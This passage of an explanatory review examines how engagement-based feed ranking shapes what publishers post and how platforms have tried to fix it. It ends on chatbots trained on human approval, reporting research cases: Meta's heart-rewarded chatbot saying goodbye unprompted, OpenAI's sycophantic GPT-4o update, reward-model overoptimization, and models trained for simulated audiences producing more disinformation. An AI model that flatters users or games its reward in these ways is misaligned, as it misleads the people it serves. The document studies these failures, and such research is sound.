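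When all readers were equally willing to highlight, the same increase in η instead reduced the average distance from the truth from 2.4 to 1.7, because reactions came mainly from the large group of readers near the centre. Germano and colleagues defend their assumption with data on more than 10 million US Facebook users, in which people at the political extremes shared a disproportionate amount of the political news. Sharing of sports and entertainment did not follow this pattern. The same formula might therefore spread errors about politics but useful information about non-political topics such as restaurants.

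"Misinformation" in this model means distance from the truth. The model assumes that nobody lies and that opinions centre on the right answer, so extreme positions are wrong by assumption. On a question that most people get wrong, however, the accurate item might be far from the average opinion. The model also ranks items by total clicks and highlights, whereas large platforms rank them using predictions of each viewer's reactions. In an extension with separate rankings for the two sides, personalization increased engagement and polarization but had no significant effect on misinformation.

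The model uses a fixed pool of items, so it leaves out how publishers respond to the ranking. A publisher who could choose any position to maximize popularity would choose one about 1.2 standard deviations from the truth. Adaptation would therefore probably add to the effect that Germano and colleagues found.

### Political attitudes after the 2018 change

Germano and colleagues treat Facebook's 2018 change as an increase in η and use surveys to look for its effects. They compare how attitudes changed among people with more and less exposure to Facebook.

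The Italian analysis used 26,558 survey responses from June 2017 to June 2018. Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the political centre, centre-left and centre-right. Afterwards, that share rose by 4.6 percentage points more among people who used the internet to form political opinions than among those who did not. The difference appeared in the third month. A measure of sympathy for one's own party and hostility to others also rose, by about 0.12 standard deviations according to the paper's table, though the figure in its text is 0.9.

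The US analysis compared Facebook users with users of other social media in 11,234 responses from 2016 to 2019. In its most demanding version, the share who called themselves very liberal or very conservative, initially 19%, rose by 7.2 percentage points more among Facebook users. Other versions gave estimates of 4.4 to 7.3 points, and the lowest was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

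Both comparisons assume that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The Italian survey had no questions about Facebook, and Italy's general election in March 2018 may have affected internet users differently than other people. Leaving out January to March made the estimates larger, but the data still included the months after the election. There were only six US surveys, held at irregular intervals over three and a half years.

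Neither survey measured false beliefs or exposure to false posts. The results suggest that changing a whole platform can shift attitudes, even though the 2020 Facebook experiment, which changed the feeds of only a small group of users, found no such shift. They can't show whether attitudes shifted because publishers wrote different posts or because the ranking reordered the posts they were already writing.

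### Accounts that gained from Twitter's ranking

Publishers have a reason to adapt only if the ranking rewards some kinds of behaviour over others. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, looked for such rewards in the feeds that Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected from Twitter users in February 2023. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning participants and counted how many saw each account in the chronological feed and in the ranked feed.

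Elon Musk, the platform's owner, gained the most from ranking. His account reached 94 participants in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one. Most of the other large gains went to provocative commentators and entertainment accounts. The satirical site The Onion reached 43 fewer participants in the ranked feed, the Associated Press 40 fewer and the New York Times 33 fewer.

Efstratiou and colleagues analysed 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed. A language model judged whether the text of each tweet stirred up controversy or conflict. With other features held equal, accounts that posted more of these tweets gained exposure, while accounts that posted more links or more political tweets lost it. A reply or retweet from Musk was associated with reaching 1.5 more of the 376 participants.

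Right-leaning accounts gained more exposure than left-leaning or neutral ones, but they had no advantage over neutral accounts once the analysis included other account features. On average, 30% of right-leaning accounts' tweets were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones, and Musk interacted with right-leaning accounts more often. The extra exposure may therefore have come from a style of posting that an account of any political leaning could adopt.

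Efstratiou and colleagues may have overstated this reward because they judged each account's agitation by the tweets that appeared in participants' feeds, some of which the ranked feed had already selected. If Twitter promoted an account's angriest tweets, an account that gained exposure would look angrier than it was. The data also cover only 17 days, so they can't show whether anyone changed their style in response. The analysis did not check whether tweets were true.

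### Deceptive networks and the people who share their posts

Some groups produce posts to reach as many people as possible. Appel, Kim and colleagues, in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (2026), studied 49 networks that used false identities and that Meta removed. Thirteen covertly tried to manipulate public debate, and 36 were run for profit. From June 2020 to February 2021, the networks reached at least 37 million US adults on Facebook, or 15% of active users, and 3 million on Instagram. Three networks, two of them run for profit, accounted for over 70% of the people reached.

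The largest network belonged to Rally Forge, a US marketing firm working for the conservative non-profit Turning Point USA. Its own accounts reached 1.3 million people on Facebook, but reshares by accounts outside the network reached 13 million. Across all the networks, only 5.67% of the Facebook users who saw this material reshared it, so a small minority of users provided most of the reach. One commercial network from Kosovo reached about 10 million people with a hijacked comedy page and six fake accounts, which posted memes and links to websites that copied Fox News.

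These networks succeeded by making posts that strangers would share, and Facebook's formula also rewarded sharing. Politics and social issues were the most common subjects even for the commercial networks, which suggests that their owners found politics effective at attracting an audience. Appel and colleagues included only commercial networks that had posted some political material, but they did not require politics to be a main subject.

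It is unclear how much the ranking contributed. In an exploratory analysis, Facebook users whose feeds were chronological or contained no reshares saw fewer of the networks' posts. They also used Facebook less, and too few of them had seen such posts for the researchers to separate the effect of the feed from the effect of using Facebook less.

"Deceptive" refers to the networks' identities, so many of their posts may have been accurate. The posts averaged only 0.3% of the political content viewed by study participants who saw any of them. Eight of the networks reached fewer than 1,000 Facebook users each. Because results are so uneven, an owner who can't predict which posts will spread may still do well by trying many and copying the few that succeed.

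### AI-generated posts made for reach

Generative AI makes this approach much cheaper. A post is profitable on average if its chance of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds its cost. If a successful post earns $1,000 and each attempt takes $20 of someone's time, the poster breaks even at a 2% chance of success. If an AI model can produce the post for five cents, the poster breaks even at a chance of 1 in 20,000.

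When posts are cheap to produce, owners can also select harder for engagement. If engagement follows a bell curve across an owner's posts, the best of 10 averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The owner can then ask the model for variations on the best post. Even an owner with no interest in deceiving anyone can end up with false posts that spread well, because this process selects only for engagement.

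DiResta and Goldstein (2024) documented an early form of this business in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*. They studied 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Some pages sent visitors to low-quality websites, and others tried to sell products that did not exist. One post with an AI-generated image got 40 million views and was among the 20 most-viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023.

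In Science Feedback's European sample of October 2025, about a quarter of the false or misleading TikTok posts contained AI-generated images or video. The sample doesn't show how many people made such posts for money.

Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes the misinformation premium as "a structural feature of how most platforms amplify content". Whatever causes the premium, it could attract people who choose their material for its reach. But the premium is a comparison between different accounts, so it doesn't show that an accurate account would gain by switching to false claims.

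X has labels for posts designed to attract replies and for replies written by AI, which suggests that the company has seen people adapt to its formula. Those people can adapt to the labels too, for example by writing posts that provoke replies without looking designed to do so.

### Why experiments on individual users miss this effect

Clementson argues that experiments on a few users can show whether ranking changes the person viewing the feed, but that they leave publishers' incentives unchanged. Ranking, in Clementson's view, is also a "selection environment" that changes the supply of posts for everyone. Experiments could therefore find small or mixed effects on individuals even if ranking has a large effect on the supply. The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further and argues that social media's largest effect by far is the audience's effect on producers. He considers the focus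 on individual users a holdover from research on broadcasting.

In the invented example of insulting posts, an experiment could miss most of the ranking's effect. Switching a few users to the chronological feed after ten months would cut the insulting share of what they saw from 28.1% to 24.6%, a drop of 3.5 percentage points. But insulting posts originally made up 5% of the pool, so the ranking had added 23.1 points. The experiment would detect only about 15% of that increase.

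An experiment can miss benefits in the same way. Facebook's ranked feed in 2020 showed less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did. If the owners of those sources posted less because they were losing reach, the ranking and its filters did more good than the experiment measured.

Clementson's argument claims a large effect that the usual experiments can't detect, so it needs other tests. One test would compare the same publishers' posts on Facebook and Twitter. If the 2018 change made the Polish party more negative, its Facebook posts should have become more negative soon afterwards, while its tweets should have changed much less. Researchers could check this with archived posts from hundreds of parties and news outlets, though publishers who put the same text on both platforms would make the difference harder to detect.

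In spring 2020 Facebook removed the downstream term for civic and health posts only, which allows another test of whether publishers respond to the ranking. If they do, pages should have changed how they wrote about those subjects more than how they wrote about sport. The pandemic and the US election would make the result harder to interpret, because both gave publishers other reasons to change.

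A platform could run a cleaner test by randomizing publishers instead of readers. For six months, it could weight replies more heavily when ranking posts from randomly chosen publishers, while independent fact-checkers rated samples of all publishers' posts. If the chosen publishers began to post more false or hostile material than the others, that would be direct evidence of adaptation. If they did not, the case for a strong supply effect would be weaker, but the test would still not detect publishers who copy their competitors or enter the market because of the ranking. To measure those effects, the platform would have to vary the formula across whole countries or language communities.

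## Attempts to change what the ranking optimizes

Platforms have tried for more than a decade to fix rankings that reward the wrong posts, usually by scoring posts on more than predicted clicks, likes and shares. They have published few of the results. The fullest account is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), who held a one-day workshop with people from seven large platforms and then looked for public or leaked evidence on each point.

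Cunningham and colleagues judge changes to the ranking objective mainly by retention, or whether users keep coming back. Engagement-based ranking does well on this measure. When Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2018, they spent 3% less time on the site after ten days, and the decline was still growing when the test ended. Users in Twitter's chronological control group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. A company will want any new objective to keep most of the benefit of engagement-based ranking.

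### From clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time in 2012 reduced clicks at first but raised retention in the long run. Watch time is also flawed, because a video maker can keep viewers watching by promising a surprise and putting it off, and the payoff may never come. "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable," a YouTube director named Beaupré told PPC Land.

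In 2016 YouTube changed its recommendations to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged partly by surveying viewers, according to Fortune (2019). It asks a sample of viewers to rate a video and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. A platform can add such a prediction to the engagement score S:

S_new = S + λQ

Q is the added signal, here the predicted survey answer. The weight λ sets how much predicted engagement the platform will give up to raise Q.

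Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual posts. The main difficulty is predicting how people will answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation (0.2²). Another difficulty is that people rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale, so YouTube has tried wording the options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

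Using predicted survey answers in ranking can reduce false content even when the survey question isn't about truth. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began ranking political posts partly by its predictions of whether users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The test was too short for publishers to adapt, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report its effect on engagement.

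Surveys are harder to manipulate than likes because the platform chooses at random whom to ask and about which post. A group that wants to bury an opponent's post can't arrange for its members to be asked about it.

### Scores for quality

A quality score is the same for every viewer. It may come from paid raters, from software trained on their ratings, or from a simple rule. Facebook's "click gap" signal, for instance, draws on how much traffic a website gets independently of Facebook. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice".

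Many people at the workshop had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, especially on politics and health. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a ranking that rewards both engagement and quality shows few posts that lack both. Among the posts people see, the two can therefore look opposed even if they are unrelated.

Two companies measured what happened to engagement over time when they changed the weight on quality:

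| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality signals for a random group of users | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

In both cases, low-quality posts increased engagement at first and reduced it later. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and YouTube's change would probably have failed such a test if staff had looked only at watch time.

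The same reversal probably does not happen with false posts. YouTube's change targeted tabloid-style videos, and the most important signals in Facebook's test were those against clickbait and pages built to show advertisements. People soon notice when a headline has tricked them and may visit less often as a result, but someone who believes in an invented cancer cure does not have that reason to stay away.

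Publishers can also get around quality scores by copying. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the US, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native Americans. They mainly reposted material that had already drawn high engagement. A copied post is as well written as the original, so a platform also has to score the post's source.

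### Penalties on flagged posts

A platform can instead lower the rank of posts it has flagged as harmful. For its 2019 change to limit borderline videos, YouTube had outside evaluators assess videos, then trained software on the judgments they agreed on to find similar videos. The company reported a drop in viewing, but that figure excludes channels that users subscribed to and depends on YouTube's own definition of borderline.

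Users can move or reword posts that a platform penalizes. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) cites research on Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic. Motivated users got around the rules, and the remaining vaccine-sceptical posts became more misleading and more likely to appear in people's feeds.

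Language models can now flag posts that no human has reviewed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X, without the company's help, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). They recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence. The model flagged posts that expressed at least four, about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

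After a three-day baseline, the extension changed some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved flagged posts far down the feed, cutting exposure to them by 91%. Participants then felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group on a 100-degree scale (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel experiment, it added flagged posts, raising exposure by 23%, and participants felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to at least three years of change in American attitudes. Participants who saw fewer flagged posts also felt less angry and less sad while scrolling, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

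The effect on engagement is less clear. The 2024 version reports no statistically significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. But according to ScienceBlog, the published study found that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, though they reacted to a slightly larger share of what they saw. Hostility may not have been what held users' attention, since an exploratory analysis found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but flagged political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

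Earlier experiments on Facebook had found no effect on polarization from a chronological feed or from fewer like-minded sources. Walter Quattrociocchi, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, argued that these results are compatible with those of Piccardi and colleagues, because changing the political mix of a feed often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. Piccardi and colleagues did not check whether posts were true. One of the eight attitudes they looked for in posts, biased evaluation of politicized facts, comes close to measuring this, but a post could meet their threshold without expressing it.

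### Ranking by agreement between opponents

Another repair, bridging-based ranking, rewards posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 60% of left-leaning viewers and 4% of right-leaning viewers approve of post A, while 30% and 24% approve of post B. Average approval is 32% for A and 27% for B, so an ordinary ranking puts A first. A bridging formula might multiply the two rates instead. A then scores 0.60 × 0.04 = 0.024 and B scores 0.30 × 0.24 = 0.072, so B comes first.

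A 2020 Facebook study found that comments that engaged a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality, with less bullying and more respectful language. X uses a related signal, support from people who usually disagree, to choose which Community Notes to display. In 2022 the company's researchers found that notes with this support did better on both helpfulness and correcting false information.

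Agreement is still only a proxy for accuracy. It works against false claims that one political side rejects, but not against those that both sides believe. The claim that honey raises testosterone, for example, may appeal equally to left and right. Bridging can also lower the rank of an accurate report that one party dislikes. A group could try to game the formula with accounts that spend months behaving like members of the other side.

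The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment in which a bridging ranking increased consensus between liberals and conservatives in some cases. A different ranking, called the "intelligence algorithm", made people's factual judgments more accurate than engagement-based ranking did.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest field test. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension showed 9,386 Americans either their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or feeds altered by one of five rankings. The first ranking promoted constructive posts, and the second also demoted toxic ones. The third added posts that challenge political stereotypes, the fourth replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value, and the fifth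 added news from 95 credible sources.

Together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Only the ranking that added news and the one that promoted constructive posts while demoting toxic ones had a statistically significant effect on polarization individually. The ranking based most directly on agreement between the parties did not have a statistically significant effect on its own.

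The combined effect on polarization was barely significant at the 5% level, and polarization was one of ten main outcomes. If none of the ten had really changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would still be 40%. However, the estimates for all five rankings are in the same direction and are consistent with Piccardi and colleagues' result.

The ranking that added news did not improve people's knowledge of the news. In each survey, participants judged five recent political headlines, two of which the researchers had made false. No ranking significantly affected their scores, which were the study's closest measure of accuracy. A five-headline quiz may miss a small improvement, but the result does not support the idea that a less polarizing feed also leaves people better informed.

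Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can't assume its current ranking is the best for business. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, so the extra time on X may not be a sign of satisfaction. They may have spent longer looking for posts they liked, as Facebook users did when the company switched off most of its ranking in 2018.

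Stray and colleagues had also planned for the experiment to promote posts that showed nuance, but they dropped that part because the software meant to detect nuance mostly detected long comments. If a platform had used the software's scores to rank posts, people could have gained reach by padding their comments.

The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, and it didn't change publishers' incentives. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform adopts such a ranking. Publishers might become more constructive, but they might also learn to imitate whatever the software detects. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, several team members are building similar optional feeds for Bluesky, a smaller social network.

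### Feedback and trust buttons

Platforms can also give users more ways to react. Most offer controls such as "not interested", but at most a few percent of users use them. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed.

Negative feedback can improve a ranking even when it is rare. Facebook users gave it only about 0.5% as often as positive reactions, but in 2022 the company used it to train a model that predicted what people would dislike. Adding the model to the ranking cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10% and raised the share of posts that people said were worth their time. People also give negative feedback strategically, for instance by banding together to report opponents' posts, so some platforms limit how much reports can count or give less weight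 to users who misuse them.

A trust button would let users mark a post as reliable, separately from liking it. Researchers have tested one in simulated versions of Facebook. Participants gave more trusts to accurate posts than inaccurate ones, and their politics influenced their trusts less than their likes. In other tests, participants received trusts for sharing accurate posts, and they shared more accurate posts, even dull ones, and fewer false ones. The effect was stronger after 80 posts than after 16, and engagement did not fall.

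A trust button affects what people post as well as how the platform ranks it, so it could counter people's tendency to adapt their posts to win engagement. But participants in the sharing tests got trusts when their posts were accurate. The tests therefore show that people respond to accurate feedback, but they don't show that a real audience would provide it. If trusts increased a post's reach, partisans would have a reason to press the button for any post that helped their side. No major platform has adopted a trust button.

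### Trading engagement for credibility

To judge what a repair costs, it helps to compare rankings on two measures at once. A ranking is Pareto optimal if no available alternative does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. The set of all such rankings is the Pareto frontier. Suppose that a platform can choose among four rankings, with these invented results:

| Ranking | Likes per 100 posts seen | Credible posts per 100 |
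|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 70 |
| B | 9.8 | 85 |
| C | 8.0 | 95 |
| D | 9.0 | 80 |

A, B and C are on the frontier. D is not, because B has both more likes and more credible posts. A platform using D could therefore gain both by switching to B. Moving from A to B loses 2% of likes and adds 15 credible posts. Moving from B to C loses another 18% and adds only 10. A debate about "the" trade-off can mislead because the likes lost for each added credible post depend on where the platform starts and how far it moves.

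Facebook was probably in D's position before it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, because that change reduced misinformation without reducing activity.

Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, drew such frontiers with posts from X that had received Community Notes. They estimated each post's credibility from the notes, users' ratings of the notes, and a language model's verdict. They then built sample feeds of 50 posts in order of likes and looked for the order that maximizes:

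C − αD

C is the total credibility of the posts a user can expect to see, and D is the total number of places the posts move. For example, swapping the top two posts gives a D of 2. A large α keeps the feed close to its original order, while a small α gives priority to credibility. The method needs only the order of the posts, so a browser extension could apply it without knowing the platform's scores.

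The resulting feeds fell at most 7% short of the best possible combinations of likes and credibility, and less than 4% short for users who read about five posts. These figures measure how well the method works without the platform's scores, not how much engagement is lost by favoring credibility. Nobody read the re-ranked feeds, and "engagement" meant likes the posts had already received. Posts with Community Notes are also more disputed than most.

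A simulation by Saeed and colleagues suggests that changing what a feed optimizes could matter a great deal on one kind of platform and hardly at all on another. It compared chronological order with ranking by popularity on four kinds of platform, scoring the quality of posts from −1 to 1. Popularity ranking made no difference on a platform divided into communities, as Reddit is, and slightly raised the average quality of what people saw on networks like Facebook and Twitter. Where every post could reach everyone, as on TikTok, quality fell from 0.38 to 0.03, because a few early posts got nearly all the attention whether they were good or bad. The real TikTok predicts each viewer's reactions instead of ranking by overall popularity, so this is weak evidence about its feed.

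The live tests suggest that moderate fixes to the ranking reduce engagement only slightly. When YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, watch time initially fell by 0.5%, while the chronological feed in Facebook's 2020 experiment cut time spent by about a fifth. But no public test has measured both engagement and the accuracy of what people saw for more than a few months. A platform could do so by keeping a strong penalty on low-credibility posts for randomly chosen users for two years, while fact-checkers rated samples of what those users and a control group saw.

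### Why companies keep some repairs and drop others

Most platforms at the workshop put substantial weight on quality, and participants generally believed that many kinds of quality score improve retention. Companies also want to satisfy advertisers, regulators and app stores, and some staff care about quality for ethical reasons. In Lawfare, writers with two decades of experience working at and studying large platforms reject the view that companies care only about engagement, arguing that a company that wants to last has to keep its platform healthy.

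The people at a company who decide on a change may not be rewarded for its long-run effects. Cunningham notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that teams often have targets for short-run engagement. Such a team would find it hard to defend a fix that lowers engagement by 0.5% in its first three weeks, even if the fix is beneficial after three months.

The fixes that lasted at YouTube, ranking by watch time and by survey responses, also gave viewers more of what they valued. Measures against false content are easier to abandon because much of their benefit goes to people other than the viewer, such as the neighbours of someone who would otherwise decide against a vaccine. Two of Facebook's decisions fit this pattern. It refused to remove the downstream term from all posts if doing so would materially reduce engagement, and it withdrew its emergency election measures.

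Engagement can't explain some decisions, such as Facebook's move away from using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. Penalizing political content also exposes a company to charges of bias, and surveys offer some protection against them. Cunningham and colleagues report that a platform can look for an innocuous survey question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees say the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

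## Language models trained on human approval

Companies train chatbots partly on what people approve of. This makes chatbots the closest case where the same kind of objective as a feed's is used to write new text instead of choosing among existing posts.

### From ratings to a training objective

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give each answer a score r, usually on the assumption that:

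P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, for example, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The company then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, often with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Each step has a counterpart in the feed:

| Step | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Likes, replies, reports and other actions | Comparisons by paid raters, or users' thumbs up and down |
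| Prediction | The chance that a viewer takes each action | How much people will approve of an answer |
| Weights set by the company | One for each action | One for each reward signal, such as helpfulness or safety |
| What the score changes | The order of existing posts | The model itself, and so everything it writes |

The main difference, shown in the last row, is that a feed's score affects what people write only gradually, as publishers notice which posts do well, while training directly adjusts the model that writes the text.

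Ratings from paid raters who follow guidelines are close to stated preferences. When a company uses its customers' reactions instead, the reward becomes a form of engagement.

### Meta's heart button

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained a chatbot this way, and they name recommender systems as their inspiration. Users of Meta AI can put a heart on a response, though they do so for only about 0.1% of them. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with scores for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). They then gave hearts three different weights and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users:

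| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart to close a conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply to users who had not asked to leave.

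Hearts had looked like a sensible proxy because new users who gave them at a rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. But Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so, like X's scoring formula, it could score a false answer as highly as a true one.

### The GPT-4o update

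On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic: it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

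The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 7 on the main signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. The candid answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if the thumbs signal makes up 40% of the total, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.6 to 6.2.

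OpenAI's checks before release included:

- tests of mathematics, coding and general behaviour, which mostly looked good
- safety tests, which focused on harm by malicious users
- a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version
- hands-on use by expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted users' reactions in the trial over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on them.

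OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night. On the Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to try some updates on volunteers first.

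OpenAI's published changes do not include dropping the thumbs signal, which the company describes as often useful. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considered it risky to include such data at all. OpenAI has not published the weights or a separate test of each change, so the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal. Meta's experiment is better evidence of cause because only the weight on hearts differed between its versions.

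### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimizing a language model harder against a reward model. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model's score as the "true" score instead. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's judgments, optimized a language model against one of these, and tracked the scores from both reward models.

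One way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A feed that puts one of 1,500 candidate posts at the top makes a similar selection. Gao and colleagues describe the amount of optimization by a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n sampling:

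d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The true score R, measured from the average answer before optimization, followed one of two formulas:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization counteracts the gain. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The table uses invented values for best-of-n sampling, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, and assumes that the small model's score grows as 1.2d:

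| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Small model's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 1.72 | 0.92 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The true score peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2 here. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives about the same true quality as choosing from four, although the small model's score is four times as high.

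Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better in its training data, for instance, it may go on rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Random error in the reward model is not enough to explain the decline. If the score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the highest-scoring answer would be worse than its score indicated, but quality would keep rising as selection became stronger.

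Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping training earlier. The best-of-n formula, which the researchers had chosen using values of n up to 1,000, also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

The experiment defines the large model's score as the true score, so it leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they really want. Much of the evidence on feeds concerns that gap.

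Later work found the same pattern with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model learned from a checklist of what a good medical answer contains. Its true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while its proxy score climbed to 72%.

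*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model for legal questions that, during training, went from right to wrong on 141 of 320 test questions and from wrong to right on only four. Meanwhile, its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, which made them look more professional.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the square of Gao and colleagues' distance d. In its simplest form, the law implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the limit set by data by only about 40%. Collecting more ratings therefore helps make further optimization safe, but each additional gain soon requires many more ratings.

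### Competing for simulated audiences

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition for approval makes language models write false posts. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For every item, GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers with different biographies, who each chose between two versions.

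El and Zou's simpler method was to train the model on the version that most readers preferred. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou then tested them on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked each text for harmful content, including departures from its source.

After Qwen was trained with text feedback, its social media posts beat those of its untrained version in 57.5% of contests. The share containing disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 in a set of 1,024. In one case, the news article gave the death toll of a bombing as at least 78, and the trained model's post gave it as 80.

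The table gives the share of texts with each problem before and after training with text feedback:

| Task | Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
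| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The exception was the rate of disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by 28.9% even though its posts won more contests than before.

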